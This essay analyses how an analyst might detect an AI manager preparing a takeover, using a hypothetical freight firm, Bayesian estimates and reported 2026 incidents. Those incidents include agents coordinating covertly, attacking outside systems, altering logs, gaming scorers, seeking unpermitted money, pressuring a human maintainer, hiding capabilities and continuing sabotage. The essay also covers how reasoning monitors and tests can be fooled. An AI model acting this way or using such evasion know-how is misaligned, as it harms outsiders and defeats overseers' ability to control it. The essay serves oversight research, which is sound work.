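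Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, replies to the broader hope that trade will keep humans safe. In this model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if it needs what they supply or they can inflict losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Suppose technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people could keep their old standard of living with a tenth of the world's resources. If they couldn't inflict such losses, the AI would gain by leaving them that tenth only if its output would fall by more than a tenth without them. Cotra's proposed measure, the output lost if all humans left, would therefore help show when trade had stopped protecting people.

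Even before that point, an AI that bargained hard enough could leave people worse off than they were. Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave humans alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking what they have, but thinks this is unlikely if more resources would always help it achieve its goals. Such an AI could harm people without violence by outbidding them for land and energy.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that promises between humans and AIs are hard to trust because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may jump suddenly. An AI might sincerely agree to share its profits this year but have no reason to do so once it is ten times as powerful.

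The case for lawful trade weakens premise 3, because it shows that an AI could want power and still never find takeover worthwhile. But it doesn't help an analyst much in judging an AI's intentions, because an AI manager that intends to obey the law forever will send the same quotes and pay the same taxes as one that intends to obey it for three more years. The manager might not even have decided how long it will obey the law.

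### What growth adds to the estimate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the analyst initially sees a 20 percent chance that Orrell's manager is preparing for takeover. She thinks the chance of growth like Orrell's is 95 percent if the manager is preparing and 90 percent if it is not. Out of 100 such firms, 20 would have managers preparing for takeover, and 19 of those firms would grow. Of the other 80 firms, 72 would grow. So 19 of the 91 growing firms would have managers preparing for takeover, and learning that Orrell had grown should raise her estimate from 20 percent to about 21 percent.

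Another sign might appear with probability 0.30 if a manager is preparing and 0.02 if it is not. Six of the 20 preparing firms would show it, compared with between one and two of the 80 ordinary firms. If Orrell showed the sign, her estimate should rise to about 79 percent. The likelihood ratio is 15 for this sign and only about 1.06 for growth. If Orrell didn't show the sign, her estimate would fall only to about 15 percent, because most preparing firms don't show it either.

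Many years of growth do not add up to strong evidence about an AI's intentions, because the years are not separate tests. Orrell grew last year because it could quote faster than its competitors, and it will probably grow this year for the same reason. Once the analyst knows that, she learns almost nothing new about the manager from another good year. If she treated ten years of growth as ten separate tests, she would wrongly raise her estimate from 20 percent to 30 percent.

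Suspicious behaviour is strong evidence of bad aims only if it is rare among innocent managers, and it isn't always. Mohseni gives the example of an AI that hides how capable it is. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI with good aims might hide its abilities to continue its work. When hiding takes little effort and evaluators are unlikely to detect it, every highly capable AI in the model does so, whatever its aims. Discovering that an AI had hidden its abilities would then give no evidence that it was misaligned. If the rule didn't penalise AIs for being capable, the same discovery could be strong evidence of misalignment.

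### False alarms

The result in that example depended largely on the starting figure of 20 percent. Suppose an official is screening 10,000 AI-run firms, of which 10 are preparing for takeover. She looks for the sign with the likelihood ratio of 15, which flags 3 of the 10 guilty firms and 2 percent of the 9,990 innocent ones, or about 200. Only about 1.5 percent of the flagged firms are guilty, and 7 guilty firms are not flagged.

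The evidence is as strong as it was for Orrell, but the official started with a chance of 0.1 percent for each firm, and multiplying very small odds by 15 still leaves small odds. If she checked the flagged firms for a second sign that was equally strong and unrelated to the first, she would expect to be left with about one guilty firm and four innocent ones. Growth would be nearly useless for screening, since it would flag about 9,000 innocent firms.

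Nobody knows the right starting figure, and published estimates of the chance of AI takeover can't be used for it because they cover many other routes to takeover. An analyst who reports that Orrell is 79 percent likely to be preparing for a takeover should therefore also report her starting figure. A reader who thinks 1 percent is more reasonable could then redo the calculation with the same sign and get about 13 percent.

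### Firms that run the same model

The official also assumes that the 10 guilty firms are scattered among the 10,000. Suppose instead that a single model runs 1,000 of the firms and has a 1 percent chance of being misaligned and preparing for a takeover in all of them. If no other firm is preparing, the expected number of guilty firms is still 10, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

This makes the worst case much worse, but it could make detection easier. If the model is preparing for a takeover, the sign should appear in about 300 of its 1,000 firms, compared with about 20 if it isn't. An official who could see all the firms together could easily tell 300 from 20, though she could learn very little from any one firm. She would first have to know which firms run the model, and Delaware's proposed register would not include that information.

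The advantage disappears if the false alarms have a common cause. For example, the model may have learned during training to keep large reserves of everything, for innocent reasons, and this habit could set off the alarm in all 1,000 firms. A thousand alarms would then be no more informative than one. In the extreme case where the alarm goes off in either every firm or none, seeing it in every firm would raise the estimate for the model from 1 percent to only about 13 percent.

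Good records have the same problem. A thousand firms might run the same model for two years without incident. If none of them ever gave the model an opportunity worth taking, their records show that it is competent but reveal very little about what it would do with such an opportunity. Christiano argued that all the models may behave well while takeover is impossible and may all behave badly together when it becomes possible, so the firms' combined 2,000 years of experience are less reassuring than they might look.

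### Motive and exposure

When a bank assesses a loan, it estimates how likely the borrower is to default and, separately, how much the bank would lose. Orrell's analyst could likewise separate the manager's motive, which is whatever it is trying to achieve, from Orrell's exposure, which is the damage the manager could do if that motive were bad. The analyst can learn little about motive from growth, but a great deal about exposure.

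Suppose that when the manager only set prices, a hostile one could have cost the company $2 million before anyone stopped it. Now that it also runs the fuel purchasing, the power supply and the robot warehouses, it could cost the company $60 million. If the analyst's estimate of the chance of a bad motive has risen from 20 to 21 percent, the expected loss has grown more than thirtyfold, from $400,000 to $12.6 million. Nearly all of the increase comes from the company's greater exposure. If she had ignored growth as evidence of motive and left her estimate at 20 percent, the expected loss would still be $12 million.

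Carlsmith applies a similar idea to the whole world. In what he calls a condition of global vulnerability, humanity keeps its power only because AIs choose not to seize it, or because people's efforts to limit what AIs can do are succeeding. He thinks this condition will be much harder to avoid than a single all-powerful AI. Christiano expected even good futures to reach a point where AIs acting together could take over, but only after people had good reason to believe the AIs wouldn't try. The world can therefore be highly exposed to a takeover even when the AIs' motives are good.

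Exposure can still affect what a badly motivated AI does. In the invented calculation about waiting, the AI's aim stays the same while its chance of success rises from 0.01 to 0.5 as people give it more control. Under Carlsmith's incentive conditions, a takeover attempt that was foolish in the first year could be rational in the fourth. So the analyst might keep her 21 percent estimate that the manager is misaligned and still conclude that an attempt had become more likely.

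### The cost of preparation

There is a serious objection to premise 4. A takeover and a freight business have different requirements, so a manager that prepares for one while running the other will at some point have to buy something the business doesn't need or pass up something it does.

Even a small diversion of revenue could become noticeable over several years. Orrell takes in $120 million a year. Suppose a loyal manager would make an average annual profit of $6 million. A disloyal manager that spent 1 percent of revenue on preparation would give up $1.2 million a year, or a fifth of that profit. The analyst might not notice in a single year, since fuel prices and demand could easily move profits by $2 million in either direction. Averaged over nine years, random swings of that size would shrink to about $700,000, and the shortfall would begin to stand out. But she would need to know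 what a loyal manager would have earned, which she could only estimate from similar firms. If the same misaligned model ran those firms too, the comparison would not reveal the shortfall.

A more careful manager could avoid the cost by taking only the steps that the business would justify anyway. Orrell would then own the same generators and robots as it would have under a loyal manager. The danger would come from ordinary growth controlled by an AI with a bad motive. Premise 4 would be true in that case, but only because the AI had done nothing extra.

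Some cases fall between these two possibilities. If two warehouse designs cost the same and only one has aisles wide enough for people, a manager could choose the other and lose nothing. A few hundred such choices, each with a good explanation, could make a company considerably harder to take back.

Actions that make sense both for business and for a takeover are less likely to supply everything a takeover needs. Freight companies need money, energy and labour, but they rarely need a way to stop their owners from switching off the AI that manages them. In *AI 2027*, too, most of the AIs' secret steps concerned authority and shutdown. So premise 4 probably holds for most of a company's growth but not for a complete set of takeover preparations, some of which would have no business purpose.

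### Strategy-stealing

Waiting helps a misaligned AI only if its influence grows faster than that of everyone who might oppose it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think that it might not grow faster. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent strategy to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The humans would have aligned AIs to help them, so they would not be at a disadvantage in planning.

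Suppose unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources and people with aligned AIs control the other 99 percent. Those people could split into 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned one, and each group could copy whatever the unaligned AIs were doing. If the copying worked, the unaligned AIs would still have about 1 percent after three years. There would be no obvious reason for their chance of a successful takeover to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and premise 3 would be much weaker.

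However, the same assumption supports premise 4. An aligned manager that wanted to keep its owners' options open would also save money, secure its own power supply and seek a larger role in the economy. If loyal AIs copy the strategies of disloyal ones, an observer will find it even harder to tell them apart by what they accumulate.

The researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also defer to their mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. People might not understand an unaligned AI's subtle strategy, and so never let their own AI copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which would leave the details to the AI. He agreed that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Orrell's board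 may have done that, and if enough boards do the same, the unaligned share will rise above 1 percent.

The assumption could also fail when everyone's AI is aligned. In a later talk, Carlsmith worried that people who care about things like beauty or preventing suffering might lose out to those with "locust-like" values, who seek growth and power for their own sake. Mohseni models a related problem among AIs, in which misaligned AIs can grow faster because they keep all their resources, while aligned ones leave some to humans. If aligned AIs leave humans 10 percent and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, the misaligned AIs will spread unless the monitors take away more than 20 percent of the resources of those they catch.

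At Orrell, the equivalent would be a manager that persuaded the board to pay smaller dividends and invest more in the business. Many honest managers give the same advice, so it would be weak evidence against any one of them. But if Mohseni's model is right and the penalties are too small, misaligned managers would become more common at the fastest-growing firms than at others. The analyst would then have reason to start with a slightly higher estimate of the likelihood of misalignment at those firms.

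## Which behaviour would separate preparation from ordinary work

Orrell's bank can learn little about the manager's aims from growth, so the analyst needs signs that are common in a manager preparing for takeover and very rare in an honest one. Five possible signs are buying more than the job requires, coordinating with AIs that belong to other owners, keeping undisclosed reserves, resisting replacement, and revealing an aim when someone tests the model or examines its internal workings.

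During 2026, investigators documented several cases of AI agents acting without permission. Most happened in cybersecurity tests, where evaluators ask models to break into practice systems, and none happened at a company like Orrell. They still help the analyst because they show what besides takeover preparation can cause the same signs.

### Resources beyond what the task needs

Suppose Orrell's depots never draw more than 2 megawatts, and the AI manager buys generators that can supply 5. It might want the extra power for computers it plans to control later. It might also expect more electric trucks, or want a spare in case one generator breaks down. Or it might have been careless, like the AI that ordered 6,000 napkins for Andon Labs' café.

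The analyst could ask an independent engineer how much capacity Orrell needs, then compare the answer with the forecast the manager wrote before the purchase. But need is partly a matter of judgement, so the engineer may give a range, such as 2 to 4 megawatts. A manager that always bought at the top of the range would then never fail the check.

Researchers had the same problem when measuring power-seeking. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested leading models as system administrators and used other AI models as judges to flag any action that the task did not strictly require. The judges looked for self-preservation, increased autonomy, acquisition of resources, changes to the environment and concealment. They flagged too much because the task's requirements were often unclear to both the judges and the administrator. The researchers corrected for this with human ratings, which brought the rate of power-seeking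 to between 0 and about 5 percent for each model. The method caught every case of known power-seeking in a control test, so the low rates probably aren't due to missed cases.

The same action can also count as power-seeking in one situation and not in another. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulated a community of AI agents with factories, classed an attack on another agent as power-seeking if the attacker already had plenty, but as self-preservation if the attacker was trying to get the minimum it needed to survive. Buying a month's extra fuel likewise means something different in a shortage than in a glut. The analyst would have to know Orrell's circumstances at the time of the purchase, and she would probably learn about them from the manager.

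Anthropic ran a hacking exercise in which it told Claude Mythos 5, a model it releases only to selected partners, that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the model tried to get money nobody had given it by using credentials for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency. It wanted to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address for the exercise. This was plainly misconduct, but the sum was small and the purpose was immediate. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. In both cases, the assigned task is enough to explain why the model overstepped.

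### Coordination between agents of different owners

Every day, Orrell's manager asks other companies' AIs for fuel prices and agrees delivery times with them. The analyst would worry about messages that served neither company's business, or about several managers making the same odd purchase in the same month. She could ask Orrell for its messages and compare them with the orders that followed.

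The most thoroughly investigated case of unpermitted coordination took place inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Staff from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group.

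The agents' main motive for attacking Hugging Face was apparently to learn how an automated scorer worked, which is much narrower than the scale of the attack suggests. Some of the exercises accidentally had no solution, and agents stuck on these were still trying to get a passing score. They expected the scorer to read the record of their work and look for cheating, but OpenAI was not running that check.

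Some agents risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that would help the others. This is evidence against one objection to Karnofsky's argument, namely that separate AIs would have no reason to cooperate. But these agents ran on the same or similar models, had similar exercises and belonged to one owner, so the incident doesn't show that an AI managing a freight company would make sacrifices for a power company's AI.

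It does suggest one way the analyst's check could fail. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks. If Orrell's manager and its fuel supplier's manager ran on the same model, the analyst might read an agreement between them without recognising it.

Managers at different firms could also start misbehaving in the same way without any agreement between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules required agents to report the fault and forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent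 of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, no agents cheated. The result depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems and Vaid planted most of the first cheats, so the rates may not apply to running a business.

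The network result suggests a way to look for the cause of bad behaviour. Suppose many AI freight managers hide fuel from their owners, and this is common among those that share a booking platform but rare among the others. If they all run on the same model, a fixed aim in that model would probably have produced the behaviour off the platform too, so the managers are probably influencing one another. They might be copying one another or working together, and messages that assign jobs would point to the second. In the OpenAI incident, a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

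Stopping the first agent that cheats might not stop others from cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated anyway.

### Undisclosed reserves and altered records

The analyst would worry more about prepaid computing time that was missing from every report to the board than about a large generator beside a public road, because an honest manager has more reason to buy too much of something than to hide it. But AI managers can keep poor records, as Andon Labs' agents did, so a payment missing from Orrell's accounts could be an error.

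To check, an auditor would bypass the manager and write to banks and suppliers to ask what they hold for Orrell. If a supplier reported a balance missing from the accounts, she would have found a reserve, but she wouldn't know what it was for. She would also miss anything held by a company she didn't know to contact.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 hacking tests on imitations of corporate networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. In one case, an agent left account access and written instructions so that other agents in the same test could coordinate. As UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so the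 same models would probably do such things less often in ordinary use.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents it assessed. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of them. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not humans. The alterations the researchers noticed were small trials, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. An altered log at Orrell would be a serious finding, but the manager might only be covering up a missed delivery target.

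None of these investigations found an AI building up resources for later use against humans. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and the OpenAI agents were working toward a passing score. However, the runs Anthropic studied lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the OpenAI investigation covered less than three weeks. Plans that take years would have had little time to show, so these incidents are only weak evidence that no model has such plans.

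### Resistance to being reversed or replaced

A manager that refused to hand over its passwords to the board would alarm any lender, but most resistance is harder to interpret. The manager might only be refusing an order from someone with no authority over it, as Andon Labs' agent did. A good manager might also argue against being replaced in December, when the depots are busiest.

The board could hold a drill in which human staff run one depot for a weekend. The analyst would see whether the manager handed over its notes and access promptly, and how many deliveries the staff missed. A manager that was preparing for takeover but could wait would pass easily, because it would regain control on Monday. The drill is therefore better at measuring how much Orrell depends on the manager than at detecting preparation.

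In *SysAdmin*, models resisted changes to their goals and exploited loopholes in their instructions more markedly than they sought power. The researchers classed both as misaligned behaviour but not as power-seeking. A model that has learned to finish whatever it starts may resist a new instruction only because it interferes with the old one.

Models in the Anthropic incidents sometimes stopped or tried to stop. One research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped its attack at once. This may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, found it couldn't, and then broke into other companies' systems.

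An AI could also avoid correction by undermining the research meant to correct it. UK AISI tested for this in April 2026 and found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 sabotaged safety research unprompted. The results were worse in continuation tests. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that these tests give the model a history in which it is already partway towards sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at about twice the rate of its predecessors, mostly covertly. This shows that the model will sometimes continue sabotage already under way, but not that it would start it.

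### Testing what a model will do

The analyst could learn more about the manager's aims if someone tested the model itself. The simplest test is to ask it, but an AISI investigation shows that such answers can be very weak evidence.

During AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

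After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample when it was left to continue. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had said attacking would harm real people. An analyst who asked Orrell's manager whether it would ever act against its owners might get a correct and reassuring answer that was a poor guide to what it would do during a difficult task.

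Testers therefore put more weight on what models do. AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had to finish a hacking exercise, had already failed several times, and could reach outsiders unconnected to the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to one of these outsiders, and the main reason found in its reasoning trace when it held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
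|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 held back mainly because the attack was wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier. At Orrell, a clean record could also mean either that the manager respects its limits or that it has not yet found a way around them.

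Anthropic got similar results when it replayed the AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, because its actions would then hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra reasoned in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent figure may be too high.

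A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of its runs. The later Anthropic models considered this much more often, and they are also the ones with misbehaviour rates near zero. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had better aims or were better at spotting the test.

That uncertainty matters most for a patient misaligned AI manager, which would behave well in any test it recognised. A clean test result is much better evidence against clumsy or impatient misbehaviour than against a manager of this kind.

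A bad result is harder to dismiss. Mythos 5 described its target as simulated while attacking a real person, so a tester can't assume that a model would stop if the target were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

Testers also have to choose what goal to give the model. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested agents in seven setups that varied whether they had an explicit long-term goal, hints, outside pressure and oversight. The long-term goal was the key trigger for scheming (the covert pursuit of an objective), and current agents often did not scheme reliably until someone gave them such a goal. This is reassuring about models with short tasks but less so about Orrell, whose board might well tell its manager to make the company the largest carrier in the region within five years.

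### Reading the model's reasoning and internal states

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor can read it. In July 2026, Anthropic read its models' reasoning and announced that they had apparently attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of a simulation. By September, it instead thought that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and said it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what it wrote.

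AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that the model gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the answer that would let it carry on.

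This kind of reasoning can mislead monitors as well as auditors. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Orrell's manager could similarly write a sincere business case for each generator without ever writing down the aim that made it favour generators.

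Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, might reveal what the model's written reasoning leaves out. A common tool is a probe, a detector that researchers train on a model's internal activity in two known situations. Vaid trained one on a small open model to recognise when someone had told the model that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 was the reading for an agent working alone and 1 was the reading after explicit permission, agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The model seems to have treated the label partly as permission, which helps explain why so many agents copied the cheat.

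A probe for takeover preparation would be much harder to build. Vaid could produce examples of permission by writing a sentence, but nobody has a collection of managers known to be planning a takeover over several years. Researchers could train a model to imitate one, but its internal state might differ from that of a real one. In the September assessment, Anthropic's interpretability work on Mythos 5 gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. At present, an auditor could use such a reading to support other evidence but not rely on it alone.

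Pre-release audits have also missed serious problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means, but it has since added such an exercise. UK AISI had pointed out in November 2025 that it is much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance than to measure what it can do.

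### The model and the firm

Tests of the model have these weaknesses, but the analyst could still learn more about the manager's aims from them than from Orrell's accounts. Orrell bought its generators once, under one set of conditions, while a tester can give the same model the same decision a hundred times and change one fact.

Suppose the tester writes two versions of the generator purchase. In both, the price is the same and human dispatchers are ready to take over at once if the manager loses power, so the business would lose nothing. The generators would keep the manager's computers running only in the first version. If the model bought them 90 times out of 100 in the first version and 50 times out of 100 in the second, it would be giving its own survival more weight than the needs of the freight business would justify. That preference might be a harmless habit from training, but the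 tester could vary other facts to find out how far the model would go to satisfy it.

The tester can also offer opportunities that Orrell would never knowingly offer, such as a chance to disable the owners' controls. If many companies run the same model, one careful study is relevant to all of them.

The study would still have to resemble the job. Vaid's agents behaved very differently when they worked alone than when they saw a teammate's cheating accepted, though the model and the rule against cheating were the same. A model that passed its tests alone might behave differently at Orrell after a year of accumulated notes and daily dealings with other companies' AIs. The study would need to include those notes, simulated trading partners and the board's five-year goal.

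A bank could not easily commission such a study. METR and Redwood's investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model involved, and how its behaviour arose in training was outside their scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced those motives.

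Until companies do that routinely, the analyst will depend on what developers and government institutes publish. To use it, she would need to know exactly which version of a model Orrell runs, because versions can behave very differently. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1.

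## Telling takeover from gradual disempowerment

A thorough study of the model that runs Orrell might find no hidden aim because the model might not have one. People could still lose control of important decisions to AIs that never tried to take it. The argument's second conclusion is that this gradual disempowerment follows mostly the same course as a takeover, so an assessor needs to know where they diverge and how much the difference matters.

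### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies and governments give ordinary people much of what they want. One is that people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The less obvious reason is that institutions have never been able to run without people. Companies pay wages because they need workers, the workers spend their wages on things they want, and other companies make those things. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it.

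Governments also need people's labour, taxes and consent. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $75 billion comes from wages and workers' spending. A month-long general strike would cost it about $6 billion, so its leaders have a reason to listen to the strikers. If AI companies paid $90 billion of the total, the same strike would cost less than $1 billion. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the cruellest states of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. A state that AI could staff and finance might survive without meeting those needs.

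Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. AI might take over nearly all work. Expectations could also speed up the change. If nobody thinks Orrell will employ human dispatchers in ten years, nobody will spend five years learning the job, and Orrell will need its AI manager because there will be no human dispatchers to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Losses in one area would weaken people's defences in others. For example, companies that had replaced their workers could use the profits to lobby against laws protecting human jobs. None of this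 requires an AI to seek power, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes matters worse but no resistance to it, as if a whole society would slide towards catastrophe without a serious fight. Jedlička expects people to organise, change their minds about the technology and perhaps reverse its course. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and why it might fail. But if Jedlička is right that people will fight back, an assessor shouldn't expect gradual disempowerment to look smooth, and strikes or riots over AI would not show that any AI was seeking power.

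### What makes it a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. By power he means roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, such as money or computing technology. He then asks whether AIs that gained a great deal of power would leave people with less, and describes three ways this could happen.

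Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build a good life, for instance by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over where civilisation goes.

Power over someone isn't always domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have consented and the coach works for their benefit, so the coach doesn't disempower them. The same might be true of Orrell's warehouse clerks and their AI manager if the clerks had agreed to take its instructions and it took account of their interests.

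On some accounts that Bales discusses, domination requires only the ability to control people, so a manager that could shut out its whole workforce at will, without having to consider anyone's interests, would dominate its staff even if it never did so. Gradual disempowerment could leave people in that position too, and it could certainly disenfranchise them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the losses of control described by Bales and by Kulveit and colleagues as similar. An assessor who looked only at how much power people had left could therefore confuse takeover with gradual disempowerment, which differ in whether AIs seized the power.

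Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

Carlsmith's test requires a motive as well as a seizure of power, so the AI must choose its plan partly because it expects a takeover to result. A footnote in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* allows that AIs may at first want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or a better chance of survival. Carlsmith expects them to aim directly at takeover eventually, though this could happen late.

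### Questions an assessor can ask

These accounts suggest four questions about any step that gives an AI more control.

1. Did the AI choose the step partly for the control it would bring?
2. Did people who understood the step agree to it?
3. Could they reverse it in time and at a bearable cost?
4. Has an AI used force, or refused an order it should have obeyed, to keep its position?

Motive is the hardest to establish. If an AI did want more control, we also need to know why. Orrell's manager may want control of the fuel budget simply so that it can buy fuel when prices are low. Under Carlsmith's test, the step counts towards a takeover only if the manager also expects the control to help it take power from humans.

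Consent is easy to overstate. Orrell's directors understood what the generators were, but in the misaligned version of the story they didn't know why the manager favoured generators. They may also have approved 40 purchases but never voted on whether the company should become unable to run without its manager. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay expected AIs to prefer lawful trade, but conceded that this didn't address a peaceful takeover in which humans hand over control voluntarily. Another replied that a lawful, peaceful takeover isn't necessarily voluntary, and gave an example in which AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, and their factories then multiply across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. A permit or a board vote shows that someone agreed, but the assessor still has to find out what they knew and who paid them.

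The question about reversal separates dependence from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so temporary delegation doesn't qualify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Regaining control would be extremely costly for Orrell if it had to spend $25 million and two years rebuilding its warehouses with aisles for people, and impossible if the company was certain to go bankrupt before finishing.

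A refusal is the easiest sign to observe, but it comes last, and the assessor must still ask who was behind it. If Orrell's majority shareholder had secretly told an obedient manager to ignore the board, the directors would be locked out in the same way, but this would be power concentration rather than AI takeover.

### Four histories of Orrell Freight

Suppose that Orrell makes the same purchases in each of four histories, and that in the eighth year its board votes to replace the company's AI. Losing control of one freight company would not disempower humanity, so suppose too that most large companies have a similar history.

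In the planned history, the manager has wanted power from the start and refuses to step down. In the unplanned history, it does not want power and offers to help with the handover, but the directors drop the idea when they learn that a safe handover would take three years and drive most of their customers to rivals. In the late-motive history, the manager has no plan to take power for seven years, then acquires one after an update and refuses to step down. In the mixed history, three models from different developers run Orrell's power supply, warehouses and pricing, and only the power manager is misaligned.

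| Question | Planned | Unplanned | Late motive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen partly for control? | Yes, from the start | No | Only after the update | Only by the power manager |
| Informed agreement? | To the purchases, not the reason for them | To each purchase, never to the total | To each purchase, never to the total | Not to the power manager's reasons |
| Reversible in year eight? | No, given the refusal | Only at a ruinous cost | No, given the refusal | Warehouses and pricing yes, power no |
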